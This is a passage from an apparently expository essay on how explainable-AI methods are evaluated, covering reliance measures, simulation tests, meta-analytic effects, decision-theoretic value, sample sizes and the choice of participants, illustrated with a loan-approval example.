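Suppose the loan officers, working alone, would have approved 60 of the 80 good applicants and refused 16 of the 20 bad ones, and that nobody changes a correct decision when the model agrees with it. With method A, the officers correct 18 of their 20 mistakes about good applicants, so their relative AI reliance is 0.9. But they keep only 4 of their 16 correct refusals, so their relative self-reliance is 0.25. With method B, their relative AI reliance is 0.3 and their relative self-reliance is 1.

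These figures make method B look less impressive. The officers using it reject 16 wrong outputs, but they would have refused those 16 applicants anyway. They may be mostly ignoring the model, and the explanations may not have helped them recognise any errors.

The two measures leave out cases where the person and the AI agree from the start. The reason given in *Knowing About Knowing* (2023) is that such cases don't clearly show whether the person relied on the AI. Two studies used a third approach, in which the names change again. When a user corrects her own mistake by following correct advice, this is called "appropriate reliance" under the traditional view and "beneficial over-reliance" under the third approach.

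An explanation can improve one measure of reliance and worsen another. *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024) found that relative AI reliance, which measures how well people accept good advice, was higher when explanations included examples than when they only described features. But explanations with examples also lowered relative self-reliance, which measures how well people resist bad advice, by an estimated 1.0% to 24.6% compared with no explanation. Their rank therefore depends on whether rejecting good advice or accepting bad advice is the worse mistake.

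Mishra, Holstein and colleagues (2026), in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, asked 240 people to assess used-car prices with an AI that combined photographs and technical specifications. Written explanations made people's decisions more accurate by making them follow the AI's advice more often, whether it was right or wrong, without helping them judge it any better. Some participants also saw the AI's separate conclusions from the photographs and the specifications. They followed the advice more when the two conclusions agreed than when they differed, although the AI was right 75% of the time in both cases.

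If an AI is right 75% of the time and people start following 10 percentage points more of both its correct and its wrong outputs, their appropriate trust gains 7.5 points from the correct outputs and loses 2.5 from the wrong ones. It rises by 5 points overall, even though they are no better at recognising mistakes.

### Predicting the model's output

Appropriate trust also depends on what people know about the task. An experienced loan officer may notice a bad recommendation regardless of the explanation. Forward simulation tests her understanding of the model more directly by asking her to predict its output, whether or not that output is correct. *Calibrating Trust of Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems with Decompositional Probes* (2022) describes such tests as among the few with human participants that assess explanations rather than people's preferences. *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help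 Users Predict Model Behavior?* (2026) cites the view that this kind of prediction is a special case of faithfulness in which the predictor must be a person or a language model.

The test is easy to get wrong. A LIME explanation includes the model's predicted probability, so a participant who sees it next to the case being tested can just read off the answer. Hase and Bansal therefore used different cases for explaining and testing. Their forward test had four steps:

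1. Participants studied 16 cases with the model's outputs but no explanations.
2. They predicted the outputs for 16 or 32 new cases.
3. They studied the original 16 cases again, this time with explanations.
4. They predicted the outputs for the new cases again.

The change between the second and fourth steps measures what the explanations added. Hase and Bansal also balanced the cases the model got right against those it got wrong, so that participants couldn't do well just by giving the true answer.

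In a second test, counterfactual simulation, participants saw a case, the model's output and an explanation, then predicted the output for an edited version of the case. The table shows the change in accuracy for each test, in percentage points, with the text and income data combined.

| Method | Forward simulation | Counterfactual simulation |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +5.70 | +5.25 |
| Anchor | +0.86 | +5.66 |
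| Decision Boundary | −0.92 | +2.48 |
| Composite | −2.07 | +7.36 |
| Prototype | −2.64 | +9.53 |

Between the two tests, Prototype goes from last to first and LIME from first to fourth. Only Prototype's gain in the counterfactual test was statistically significant, so the changes in rank could be due to chance. Even so, the results don't support assuming that a method that ranks first on one test would also rank first on the other.

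In the credit model, s = 0.6·max(x1, x2) + 0.2·x3, the choice of edited cases can matter. A user sees the explanation for the applicant with a payslip, a tax return and a clean record, who scores 0.8. To predict another applicant's score, she subtracts from 0.8 the attributions of whatever that applicant lacks.

| New applicant | Actual score | Predicted from occlusion | Predicted from Shapley values |
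|---|---|---|---|
| One document and a clean record | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| Both documents, no clean record | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| One document only | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Clean record only | 0.2 | 0.8 | 0.2 |
| Nothing | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

Each row with one document covers two applicants, so there are seven applicants in all. Occlusion predicts five of the seven scores exactly and the Shapley values predict three. If the bank approves everyone who scores at least 0.5 and the user only has to predict approval, both methods get five right. Occlusion wrongly predicts approval for the two applicants without proof of income, and the Shapley values wrongly predict refusal for the two with one document and nothing else. A researcher who tested only applicants without proof of income would rank the Shapley values first.

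Even perfect simulation would not guarantee good lending decisions, because a loan officer who knows the model's whole formula can predict every score without knowing which applicants will default.

### Language models as test participants

Simulation tests with people are expensive, so some researchers have language models make the predictions. Poché, Jourdan and colleagues (2026), in *Limitations of Automated Simulatability*, tested whether this works for feature attributions, written justifications and explanations that describe a model through concepts. The model being explained was wrong on half of the test cases, so a simulator that always gave the true answer would score 0.5.

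Simulators that knew only the task and the names of the possible answers scored above 0.7 on several datasets. They must have reproduced at least 40% of the model's errors without seeing any of its outputs. Adding explanations made little difference. In a task about people's professions, one explanation listed words such as "teeth" as evidence that someone was a dentist, while another listed "professor" and "faculty" as evidence against it. The average score was 0.712 with either explanation.

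Replacing the answers with labels such as "Class 1" stops the simulator from solving the task directly, but an explanation can then help just by revealing what the labels mean. Poché and colleagues added a dummy explanation that gave only the profession or category each label stood for. It beat every real concept method, although it contained no information about how the model worked. They recommend including such a dummy in these tests and using more cases where the model is wrong.

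### What explanations add to AI advice

*How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) combines the results of 33 studies from 27 articles. In every study, people classified cases and the researchers counted correct decisions. Haag measured effects in standard deviations, so an effect of 1 equals the typical spread between participants' scores.

People with AI advice and explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people with no help, with a 95% interval from 0.28 to 0.76. Most of this benefit came from the advice. In a comparison covering 7,706 participants, adding explanations to AI advice improved performance by only 0.09 standard deviations, which would be less than one percentage point if participants' accuracy had a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

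| Studies | Effect of adding explanations | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.09 | 0.01 to 0.16 |
| Low risk of bias | 0.05 | −0.04 to 0.14 |
| Some concerns about bias | 0.11 | −0.04 to 0.25 |
| High risk of bias | 0.28 | 0.11 to 0.45 |
| Feature attribution | 0.11 | 0.02 to 0.19 |
| Examples | 0.07 | −0.14 to 0.27 |
| Counterfactuals | −0.02 | −0.26 to 0.21 |

The risk of bias reflects problems such as unclear assignment of participants to groups or excluding participants after the experiment began. The effect differed significantly between the three levels of risk and was largest in the high-risk studies. Without those studies, the overall effect fell to 0.07 and was no longer statistically significant. Haag calls the effect in the studies at the middle level of risk significant, although the reported interval includes zero.

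Haag's "low risk" rating was also fairly generous, because it allowed studies whose only problem was the lack of a published plan. However, leaving out any single study barely changed the overall result, and a test for selective publication found no sign of it. Adding a typical explanation may have a small benefit, but these studies give little reason to expect a large one.

The results don't support ranking the three types of explanation. Feature attribution had a significant effect and counterfactuals did not, but the difference between the types was not significant (p = 0.49). The interval for counterfactuals includes both a harmful effect and a benefit larger than the average for feature attribution. The types could still differ in ways that these studies could not detect.

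A bank choosing between occlusion and Shapley values learns even less, because both are feature attributions. Haag could not compare specific methods or test whether more accurate explanations helped more, because most studies didn't report the necessary information or were too similar. Haag also excluded studies in which people predicted a model's output or saw explanations only after the task, so the analysis can't show whether explanations teach people something they could use later.

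Haag's measure of performance has the same weakness as appropriate trust because it combines over-reliance and under-reliance. An average effect close to zero could mean that explanations changed nothing, or that they made people accept more good advice and more bad advice.

### Putting a value on an explanation

In *Explanations are a Means to an End*, Guo, Ustun and Hullman (2025) propose valuing an explanation by how much it improves a particular decision. The researcher has to specify the possible actions, the unknown facts that determine whether an action is good, how likely those facts are, and the payoff for each combination of action and facts. For the bank, the actions are to lend or refuse, the unknown fact is whether the applicant will repay, and the payoffs could use the costs of 5 and 1 from the earlier example.

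Guo and colleagues compare people with an ideal decision-maker who knows all the probabilities and always takes the best action. If R(V) is the average payoff that this decision-maker gets after seeing information V, they define three values:

theoretic value = R(case details) − R(nothing)

human-complementary value = R(case details) − R(people's decisions without the explanation)

behavioural value = people's average payoff with the explanation − their average payoff without it

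There are three quantities to measure: the most that anyone could gain from looking at individual cases, how much of that gain people leave unused in their own decisions, and what the explanation achieves.

For the bank's 100 applicants, the best policy without any case details is to refuse everyone, at a cost of 80. If an ideal reader of the files could reduce the cost to 20, the theoretic value is 60. The officers' own decisions, with 20 good applicants refused and four bad ones accepted, cost 40. That is 20 more than the ideal reader's decisions, so the human-complementary value is 20. If a recommendation without an explanation doesn't change the officers' decisions, method B has a behavioural value of 6, because it reduces the cost from 40 to 34, and method A has a behavioural value of −42. Yet both methods raise appropriate trust from 76 to 82.

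Guo and colleagues also prove that an explanation cannot help the ideal decision-maker if she already has the case details and the model's output. The explanation is calculated from them, so it contains no new information about whether the applicant will repay. Any benefit comes from helping real people use information they would otherwise have missed. Ranking explanations only by how much information they contain may therefore fail to predict which one helps people most.

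In *Why does explainable AI miss the mark?*, Jessica Hullman recommends calculating the theoretic and human-complementary values before testing an explanation. If either value is small, the task leaves little room for improvement, and a disappointing result is weak evidence about the explanation's quality. Guo and colleagues found an example when they reanalysed two earlier studies. Explanations barely changed how accurately people judged the sentiment of product reviews, and the calculations suggested that those explanations could add little to what people already knew. Explanations raised accuracy by 7 to 10 percentage points when people tried to recognise fake hotel reviews, a task they did poorly on their own.

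This approach makes the payoffs explicit, but somebody still has to choose them. A doctor may consider a missed diagnosis worse in a young patient than in an old one. When the payoffs are uncertain, Guo and colleagues suggest calculating the values for a range of payoffs and reporting the worst case. One source of information may be better for every possible decision, but the ranking often changes with the payoffs, as it does for methods A and B.

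A reader of Hullman's article raised a different objection. A model might reject a loan applicant because she is transgender and therefore has less job security. A loan officer who learns this might think the reason unfair and approve the loan, even if the model's prediction is accurate. The explanation would then score as harmful on a measure that counts only repayments. Hullman agrees that a fuller theory should cover cases where the researcher has specified the decision wrongly.

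### What the field measures at present

Few researchers test explanations on real tasks. For *Position: Explainability Research Must Prioritize Foundations over Ad-hoc Methods*, Moshkovitz, Srinivas and colleagues (2026) had a language model answer questions about 617 papers on explainable or interpretable models from three leading machine-learning conferences. According to its answers, 77% of the papers proposed a new method, 56% claimed to test faithfulness and 11% included a user study. Only about a quarter were mainly about post hoc explanations, again according to the model, so the figures describe a wider field. In a sample of 25, the model's answers matched the researchers' own 88% of the time.

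Moshkovitz and colleagues also surveyed 34 people who had used explanation methods. 44.1% said they didn't know how to check an explanation's quality, and 52.9% had chosen a method partly because it was easy to use or well documented. People who found explanations useful may have been more likely to respond.

They argue that the field has developed methods before deciding what the methods should achieve. In their checklist, they ask authors for a precise definition, claims that an experiment could refute, a test of faithfulness, a concrete use and an evaluation with people in the intended setting. User studies should measure whether explanations improve performance on a task, not whether users find them satisfying, plausible or faithful. Where such studies cost too much, a computed metric could replace them, but only after researchers have shown that it predicts people's performance on that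 task. For example, before using comprehensiveness to choose a method, a bank would need evidence that its officers made better loans with explanations that scored higher on it.

Moshkovitz and colleagues discuss the objection that useful standards may emerge from trying out many methods, as happened in deep learning. They reply that deep learning had a clear sign of progress, more accurate predictions, and that explanation research has no equivalent. In *Explainability Research Must Focus on Foundations rather than Ad hoc Methods*, a blog post about their paper, Srinivas (2026) hopes for a shared challenge like ImageNet, the image-recognition contest that gave computer vision a common measure of progress. The paper does not call for a universal benchmark, because tasks and users differ. A shared challenge for one task, such as finding errors in loan recommendations, would be compatible with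 both views, but its winner might not be the best method for another task.

### Good decisions from false explanations

Guo and colleagues' reanalysis of the hotel reviews provides some evidence that people can make good decisions with an explanation that misdescribes the model. Heatmaps from LIME, which highlighted words that mattered to the model, raised people's accuracy by 10 percentage points (95% interval 7 to 13). Heatmaps that highlighted random words raised it by 7 points (95% interval 3 to 10), though they contained no information about the model's reasons. The random heatmaps may have made people read more carefully, but the comparison doesn't establish why they helped.

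The same could happen at the second bank from the earlier sections, whose model, 0.6 + 0.2·x3, does not use proof of income. Suppose the model gives an applicant with only a clean record a score of 0.8, and a faulty explanation attributes most of that score to a payslip. A loan officer sees no payslip in the file and refuses the loan, and the applicant would have defaulted. Because the officer made a good decision, the explanation counts as a success under appropriate trust. But an auditor who read the same explanation would wrongly conclude that the model uses income.

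Guo and colleagues could reply that the auditor faces a different decision, and that the false explanation would do badly if researchers tested it on her task. This is a good answer when the bank knows in advance who will use an explanation and for what. It is weaker when the bank also sends the explanation to applicants, keeps it for regulators or uses it to improve the model, because a test with loan officers covers none of these uses.

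Moshkovitz and colleagues consider faithfulness necessary in most cases but not sufficient. They allow an exception when a user only wants to know whether to rely on a particular output. A warning that the model is often wrong about similar applicants might then work better than a faithful list of features. But an applicant who wants to challenge a refusal needs the model's actual reasons, however well the loan officers performed. A bank that uses one explanation for both purposes has to test both its faithfulness and its effect on decisions.

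## Who takes part in the studies, and how many

Most papers on explanations do not involve people making decisions, so they cannot measure how explanations change decisions. Estimates of the share that do involve them range from 0.7% to about a fifth.

Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) report the lowest share of papers that tested explanations with people, in *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*. They found 18,254 papers on explainable AI in Scopus, a research database, searched the titles and abstracts for phrases such as "human evaluation" and "user feedback", and read the 253 papers that matched. Sixteen were off topic, 109 had not tested their explanations with people, and 128 had. Nauta and colleagues report the highest share, with about one in five papers from leading conferences including an evaluation with users.

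The 11% that Moshkovitz and colleagues found at three machine-learning conferences lies between the two. They repeated the analysis for 2025 and found 19% at CVPR, a computer vision conference, and 20% at ACL, a language processing conference. They left out conferences on human-computer interaction, where user studies are more common.

The 0.7% figure is probably too low. It counts the other 18,001 papers as having no human evaluation, but nobody read them to check. The search matched only abstracts in which a word such as "user" came shortly before one such as "test", "evaluation" or "interview". The search terms did not include "study", so the search would have missed a paper whose abstract mentioned only a "user study". Nora Smith, one of the researchers, told MIT Lincoln Laboratory that whether a paper uses human evaluators should be easy to answer, "but it gets messy real fast".

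Other reviewers have found far more than 128 papers. *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research* (Peters and Carman, 2023) covers 220 user studies published by July 2022. *Position: Explainable AI Cannot Advance Without Better User Studies* (Pičulin, Petek and colleagues, 2025) covers 607 papers with user studies. If all 607 were among the 18,254, they would make up 3.3% of them. Suh and colleagues point out that even if their search had missed nine out of ten papers that tested explanations with people, such papers would make up only 7% of the total. Some of the other papers may not need such tests, such as those that use explanations to make a scientific discovery that experts can check directly.

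### Sample sizes without reasons

In 194 of the 220 studies (88.2%) that Peters and Carman examined, the researchers gave no reason for their number of participants. Peters and Carman accepted even a limited budget or the sample size of an earlier study as a reason. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis, which is a calculation of how many people a study needs to detect an effect of a given size. None of the 27 purely qualitative studies explained their numbers either, for example by stating that interviews stopped when new participants no longer raised new points.

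Studies that gave a reason for their sample size tended to have more participants. Calculating the sample size may have led researchers to recruit more people, but careful teams may also have more money for recruitment.

Peters and Carman also found that 150 papers (68.2%) drew conclusions that went beyond the people they had studied. For instance, one paper included the claim that "people prefer" a certain kind of explanation, though its evidence covered only its participants. One such sentence was enough to count a paper, even if the researchers had qualified their claims elsewhere, so the figure partly reflects writing style. But a bank that read only that sentence would not know that the result came from, say, forty students.

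Broad conclusions would be less worrying if they came from larger studies. Among the quantitative papers, Peters and Carman found no statistically significant link between sample size and breadth of conclusions (p = 0.061). The link became significant when they excluded papers that had not yet been peer reviewed (p = 0.027), so the evidence is mixed.

### How many people a comparison needs

Suppose a bank randomly assigns participants to see either occlusion or Shapley values and compares how many loan decisions each group gets right. The number of people it needs in each group is approximately

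n = 2·(1.96 + 0.84)² / d² ≈ 15.7 / d²

where d is the true difference between the two groups' averages, in standard deviations. The 1.96 limits the risk of finding a difference that doesn't exist to 5%, and the 0.84 gives the study an 80% chance, or power, of finding one that does. The second column of the table assumes that participants' accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points.

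| d | Difference in accuracy | People per group | People in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 points | 63 | 126 |
| 0.2 | 2 points | 393 | 786 |
| 0.13 | 1.3 points | 929 | 1,858 |
| 0.09 | 0.9 points | 1,938 | 3,876 |

The value of 0.09 is Haag's average benefit from adding explanations to AI advice. The value of 0.13 is the gap between Haag's averages for feature attributions and counterfactuals. This gap could be due to chance, but it suggests how little may separate two competent methods. Two methods of the same type, such as occlusion and Shapley values, may differ even less.

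With 50 people per group, a study has only about a 10% chance of detecting a difference of 0.13 standard deviations. In about a quarter of such studies, the worse method would have the higher average. A significant result would be misleading, because the groups have to differ by at least 0.39 standard deviations to reach significance, three times the true difference. If journals published only significant results, readers would see a few large advantages, some of them for the worse method. A nonsignificant result doesn't show that the methods are equally good, since a study this size could easily miss a gap of three or four percentage points.

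A bank needs fewer participants if everyone uses both methods, because each person serves as their own comparison. If scores with the two methods have a correlation of 0.5, about 465 participants are enough to detect a difference of 0.13, instead of 1,858. But what an officer learns from the first explanation, such as that the model needs only one proof of income, may help them with the second.

Asking each person for more decisions helps less than it seems to. If every participant makes m decisions, and a share r of the variation in correctness comes from differences between people, the study is worth about

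total decisions / (1 + (m − 1)·r)

independent decisions. Ten officers who each judge 100 loan files make 1,000 decisions. If r is 0.1, these tell the bank as much about officers in general as 92 decisions by 92 different officers.

Peters and Carman also warn that a sample can be too large, because a tiny difference becomes statistically significant if enough people take part. A bank with 3,876 participants could find that one method improves accuracy by 0.9 points and still decide that the improvement isn't worth the price of the software. The bank would do better to decide first how large a difference would matter, and then calculate how many participants it needs.

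### How selection changes the result

A larger sample gives a more precise answer about the kind of people in it, but that answer may be wrong for the intended users if they differ from the participants.

Peters and Carman describe technical background as a factor that repeatedly changes how people respond to explanations. Yet they found no sign that researchers had asked about it in 107 (70.4%) of the 152 studies that tested only lay users. For example, a bank might ask participants to predict an applicant's score after she withdraws a document. Participants who know how Shapley values work are less likely to mistake the payslip's 0.3 for the amount the score will fall. The percentages of correct predictions below are invented.

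| Participants | Shapley values | Occlusion |
|---|---|---|
| Know how Shapley values work | 80% | 70% |
| Do not know | 50% | 65% |
| Study sample, 70% of whom know | 71% | 68.5% |
| Bank's loan officers, 10% of whom know | 53% | 65.5% |

Participants in the study did 2.5 percentage points better with Shapley values than with occlusion, but the bank's own officers would do 12.5 points better with occlusion. Recruiting ten thousand more people in the same way would only make the bank more confident in the wrong method. If the researchers had asked participants about their technical background, they could have reported the two groups separately, and the bank could have worked out the last row.

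Researchers tend to recruit people they can easily reach. Suh and colleagues found that many of the 128 papers relied on college students, even when the explanations were for pilots, doctors or cybersecurity experts. Others recruited only two or three experts. Many did not disclose the participants' expertise, workplace or relationship to the researchers, so readers could not tell whether they were colleagues with a reason to be lenient. Thirteen papers did not report the number of participants. *Human-Centered Explainability in Interactive Information Systems* (2025), a survey that found similar weaknesses, recommends standard reporting guidelines for user studies.

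Researchers often have to choose between recruiting people who know the work and recruiting a large sample. *Who Benefits from AI Explanations?* (2025) lists a study of LIME, SHAP and a third method with nine air traffic controllers, and a study of logical-rule explanations with 1,324 general users. Another study included three machine-learning experts and 161 non-experts. Nine controllers are too few to separate similar methods, even though they know the work. A sample of 1,324 is large enough to detect small differences, but general users may need different explanations from professionals.

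Researchers also decide what participants compare. According to Suh and colleagues, some papers asked people to choose between a new explanation and one that was clearly worse, with grammatical errors or faulty logic. This makes it easy to get a significant result from a small study. If the new explanation scores a full standard deviation higher than the other, 16 people per group are enough. A study with those 32 people could not show whether the new explanation was better than a competent alternative. Pičulin and colleagues found that most user studies fall short on basics such as a baseline for comparison, placebo explanations or a discussion of limitations. They also found that participants and tasks often had little in common with real users and their work.

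### Participants from a few countries

Peters and Carman's second review, *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research* (2024), examined where participants came from. It used the same literature search as the first review, so most of its 206 studies are probably the same ones. In 99 of them, researchers gave no information about participants' nationality or region. Of the other 107 studies, 87 sampled only people from WEIRD (Western, educated, industrialized, rich and democratic) countries. Participants came from the United States in 53 studies, the United Kingdom in 13 and Germany in 12.

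Recruiting online does not necessarily widen the range of participants. Sixty studies used Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay, and Peters and Carman cite research finding that about 80% of its workers come from the United States. They recommend Prolific, which has a more diverse pool, or LabintheWild, a site that other researchers built to reach participants in more countries. Only 19 of the studies used Prolific.

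Peters and Carman argue that nationality could matter for explanations of a credit score, based on psychological studies of how people explain one another's behaviour. Participants from the United States tended to refer to a person's character or beliefs, while those from countries such as India, Korea and China referred more to social roles and circumstances. For example, one person might say that a nurse is helping a patient because she is kind, and another that it is her job. Of the 206 studies, 183 focused on explanations that describe factors inside the model, and only seven considered social rules, context or similar factors.

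None of the studies tested whether people from different cultures respond differently to these two kinds of explanation. The psychological findings are about explaining human beings, and people may want something different from an explanation of a scoring formula. Peters and Carman acknowledge that the data don't exist yet and that dividing the world into two kinds of culture risks stereotyping. Their argument is a reason for a bank in Seoul to run its own test before relying on a ranking from Seattle, but it can't be used to predict the result.

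In 193 of the studies (93.7%), the researchers showed no awareness that culture might limit their results. Peters and Carman also read 34 literature reviews of user studies and found that 32 did not mention that most participants were Western.

### Asking doctors

Researchers who work on medical images consult experts more often. Fotopoulos, Ladakis and colleagues (2026), in *Explainable AI in Cancer Imaging*, reviewed 371 studies from 2017 to 2024, 82% of which used only post hoc explanations. In 193 studies (52%), the researchers checked the explanations in some way, and in 178 they did not. The four kinds of check overlap slightly:

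| Kind of check | Studies |
|---|---|
| Experts or users | 104 |
| Mixed methods, usually including experts | 74 |
| Quantitative metrics | 10 |
| Comparison with clinical or biological knowledge | 8 |

Experts mostly judged whether an explanation matched their own reasoning about a diagnosis, which measures how plausible the explanation is, not how faithful it is to the model. Ten studies used metrics, but Fotopoulos and colleagues note that these mostly assessed the quality of the model's predictions rather than its explanations. The literature therefore contains few measurements of whether an explanation such as a heatmap is faithful to the model.

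Other reviewers found that researchers consult doctors less often. *A generative AI multi-agent framework with integrated XAI governance for cancer diagnostics* cites a review by Mohamed and colleagues, who found that 83% of 69 cancer studies excluded clinicians. Part of the gap may be due to differences in definition, since Fotopoulos and colleagues counted feedback on whether explanations were usable and made sense, even when a paper did not call it validation.

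Studies that involve doctors usually include very few. Ud Din, Kemna and colleagues (2026), in *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?*, found 51 studies in which clinicians evaluated explanations of medical images. The number of clinicians per study ranged from 1 to 118, with a median of 10. Together, the studies had 861 participants, less than half the number needed for a single two-group comparison to detect a difference of 0.13.

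Only one of the studies randomly assigned participants to different explanations after a power analysis. It compared counterfactual explanations with LIME and another attribution method, and the counterfactuals scored higher on understanding, trust and satisfaction. It had 118 participants, who were not experts according to Ud Din and colleagues. Although this study best met the statistical requirements, a hospital can learn little from it about how its doctors would respond.

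In a stronger test of expert performance, 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. They were right 82.5% of the time when working alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction and 88.5% when they also saw a heatmap. The last gain, of 0.8 percentage points, was not statistically significant. The heatmap may have had no effect, or a benefit too small to detect with 35 participants. The neurosurgeons went through the three conditions in sequence, so looking at the scan again could also have improved their accuracy.

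Ud Din and colleagues conclude that usefulness depends at least as much on the type of explanation as on whether one is given. Some of their support comes from studies of prostate scans. In one, ten radiologists rated attribution methods poorly, and in another, seven radiologists responded well to interactive explanations based on clinical concepts. But the two studies had different designs, and even in a well-designed experiment, groups of ten and seven would need to differ by about 1.4 standard deviations to give an 80% chance of a significant result. The contrast is a good reason to test the two types side by side, but researchers have seldom done this. Only 18 of the 51 studies explicitly asked clinicians to compare and rank explanation methods.

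Ud Din and colleagues rated only eight studies as having a low risk of bias, partly because they put every study with fewer than ten clinicians in the high-risk group, regardless of its design. They describe their thresholds as somewhat arbitrary.

### What small studies can do

Requiring hundreds of specialists in every study would be a mistake. Specialists are scarce and expensive, so the requirement would end most research with them, and many useful questions don't require a comparison of averages. A developer may want to know whether anyone misreads a chart, what information is missing or why a doctor ignores a heatmap. Interviews with a few people can answer such questions in more depth than a questionnaire sent to a thousand.

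Small studies are good at finding common problems. If a share p of users would misunderstand an explanation, the chance that at least one of n participants does so is

1 − (1 − p)^n

Suppose one loan officer in five would read the payslip's Shapley value of 0.3 as the amount the score will drop. A study with ten officers has an 89% chance of including at least one who makes this mistake, and a study with three has a 49% chance. One clear case is enough to justify rewriting the label, but the developer would still not know whether the mistake affects 10% or 40% of officers, or whether officers would do better with occlusion. Rarer mistakes are also easy to miss, since a study with ten officers has only a 40% chance of including anyone who makes a mistake that affects one in twenty.

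Peters and Carman accept small studies for quick feedback and for exploring people's experiences, if researchers explain the number of participants and limit their conclusions. Researchers described only 11 of the 220 studies in that review as preliminary, pilot or exploratory. Ud Din and colleagues suggest matching the study to the stage of development. Opinion surveys may be enough when a team is working out what clinicians need. Before deployment, the team should measure diagnostic accuracy in a controlled experiment, and regulators may need a trial with real patients. Four of the 51 studies in their review took place in or close to clinical use. In one of them, 45 emergency physicians saw an AI's predictions and heatmaps for chest X-rays during their normal work and did not change their diagnoses.

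Suh and colleagues compare groups of study participants to the datasets that researchers use to test models, in answer to the objection that a representative group is too hard to assemble. ImageNet and collections of film reviews also contain human biases, took a long time to build and may not match the intended use, but researchers use them anyway. The comparison supports testing with imperfect samples, but it is also a reason for caution, because a high score on such a dataset doesn't guarantee good results elsewhere.

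### Simulated participants

Some researchers simulate users instead of recruiting them. In the survey by Moshkovitz and colleagues, about 4% of the papers at the three machine-learning conferences claimed to have simulated a user study, compared with 8% at CVPR and 14% at ACL. The figures cover every kind of simulation, including those that use language models.

A language model standing in for study participants can quickly produce a thousand answers, but more answers would not correct the errors that Poché and colleagues and Lukassen and colleagues found in such stand-ins, such as relying on general knowledge instead of the explanation. A thousand answers from one model also don't represent a thousand different users. In the formula for repeated decisions, they would count as one participant with a very large m. As m grows, the answers become equivalent to about 1/r independent decisions,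 or ten if r is 0.1. Before a bank used simulated officers to choose between occlusion and Shapley values, it would have to show that the simulated officers ranked explanations as its real officers did, which would require enough real officers to establish a ranking.
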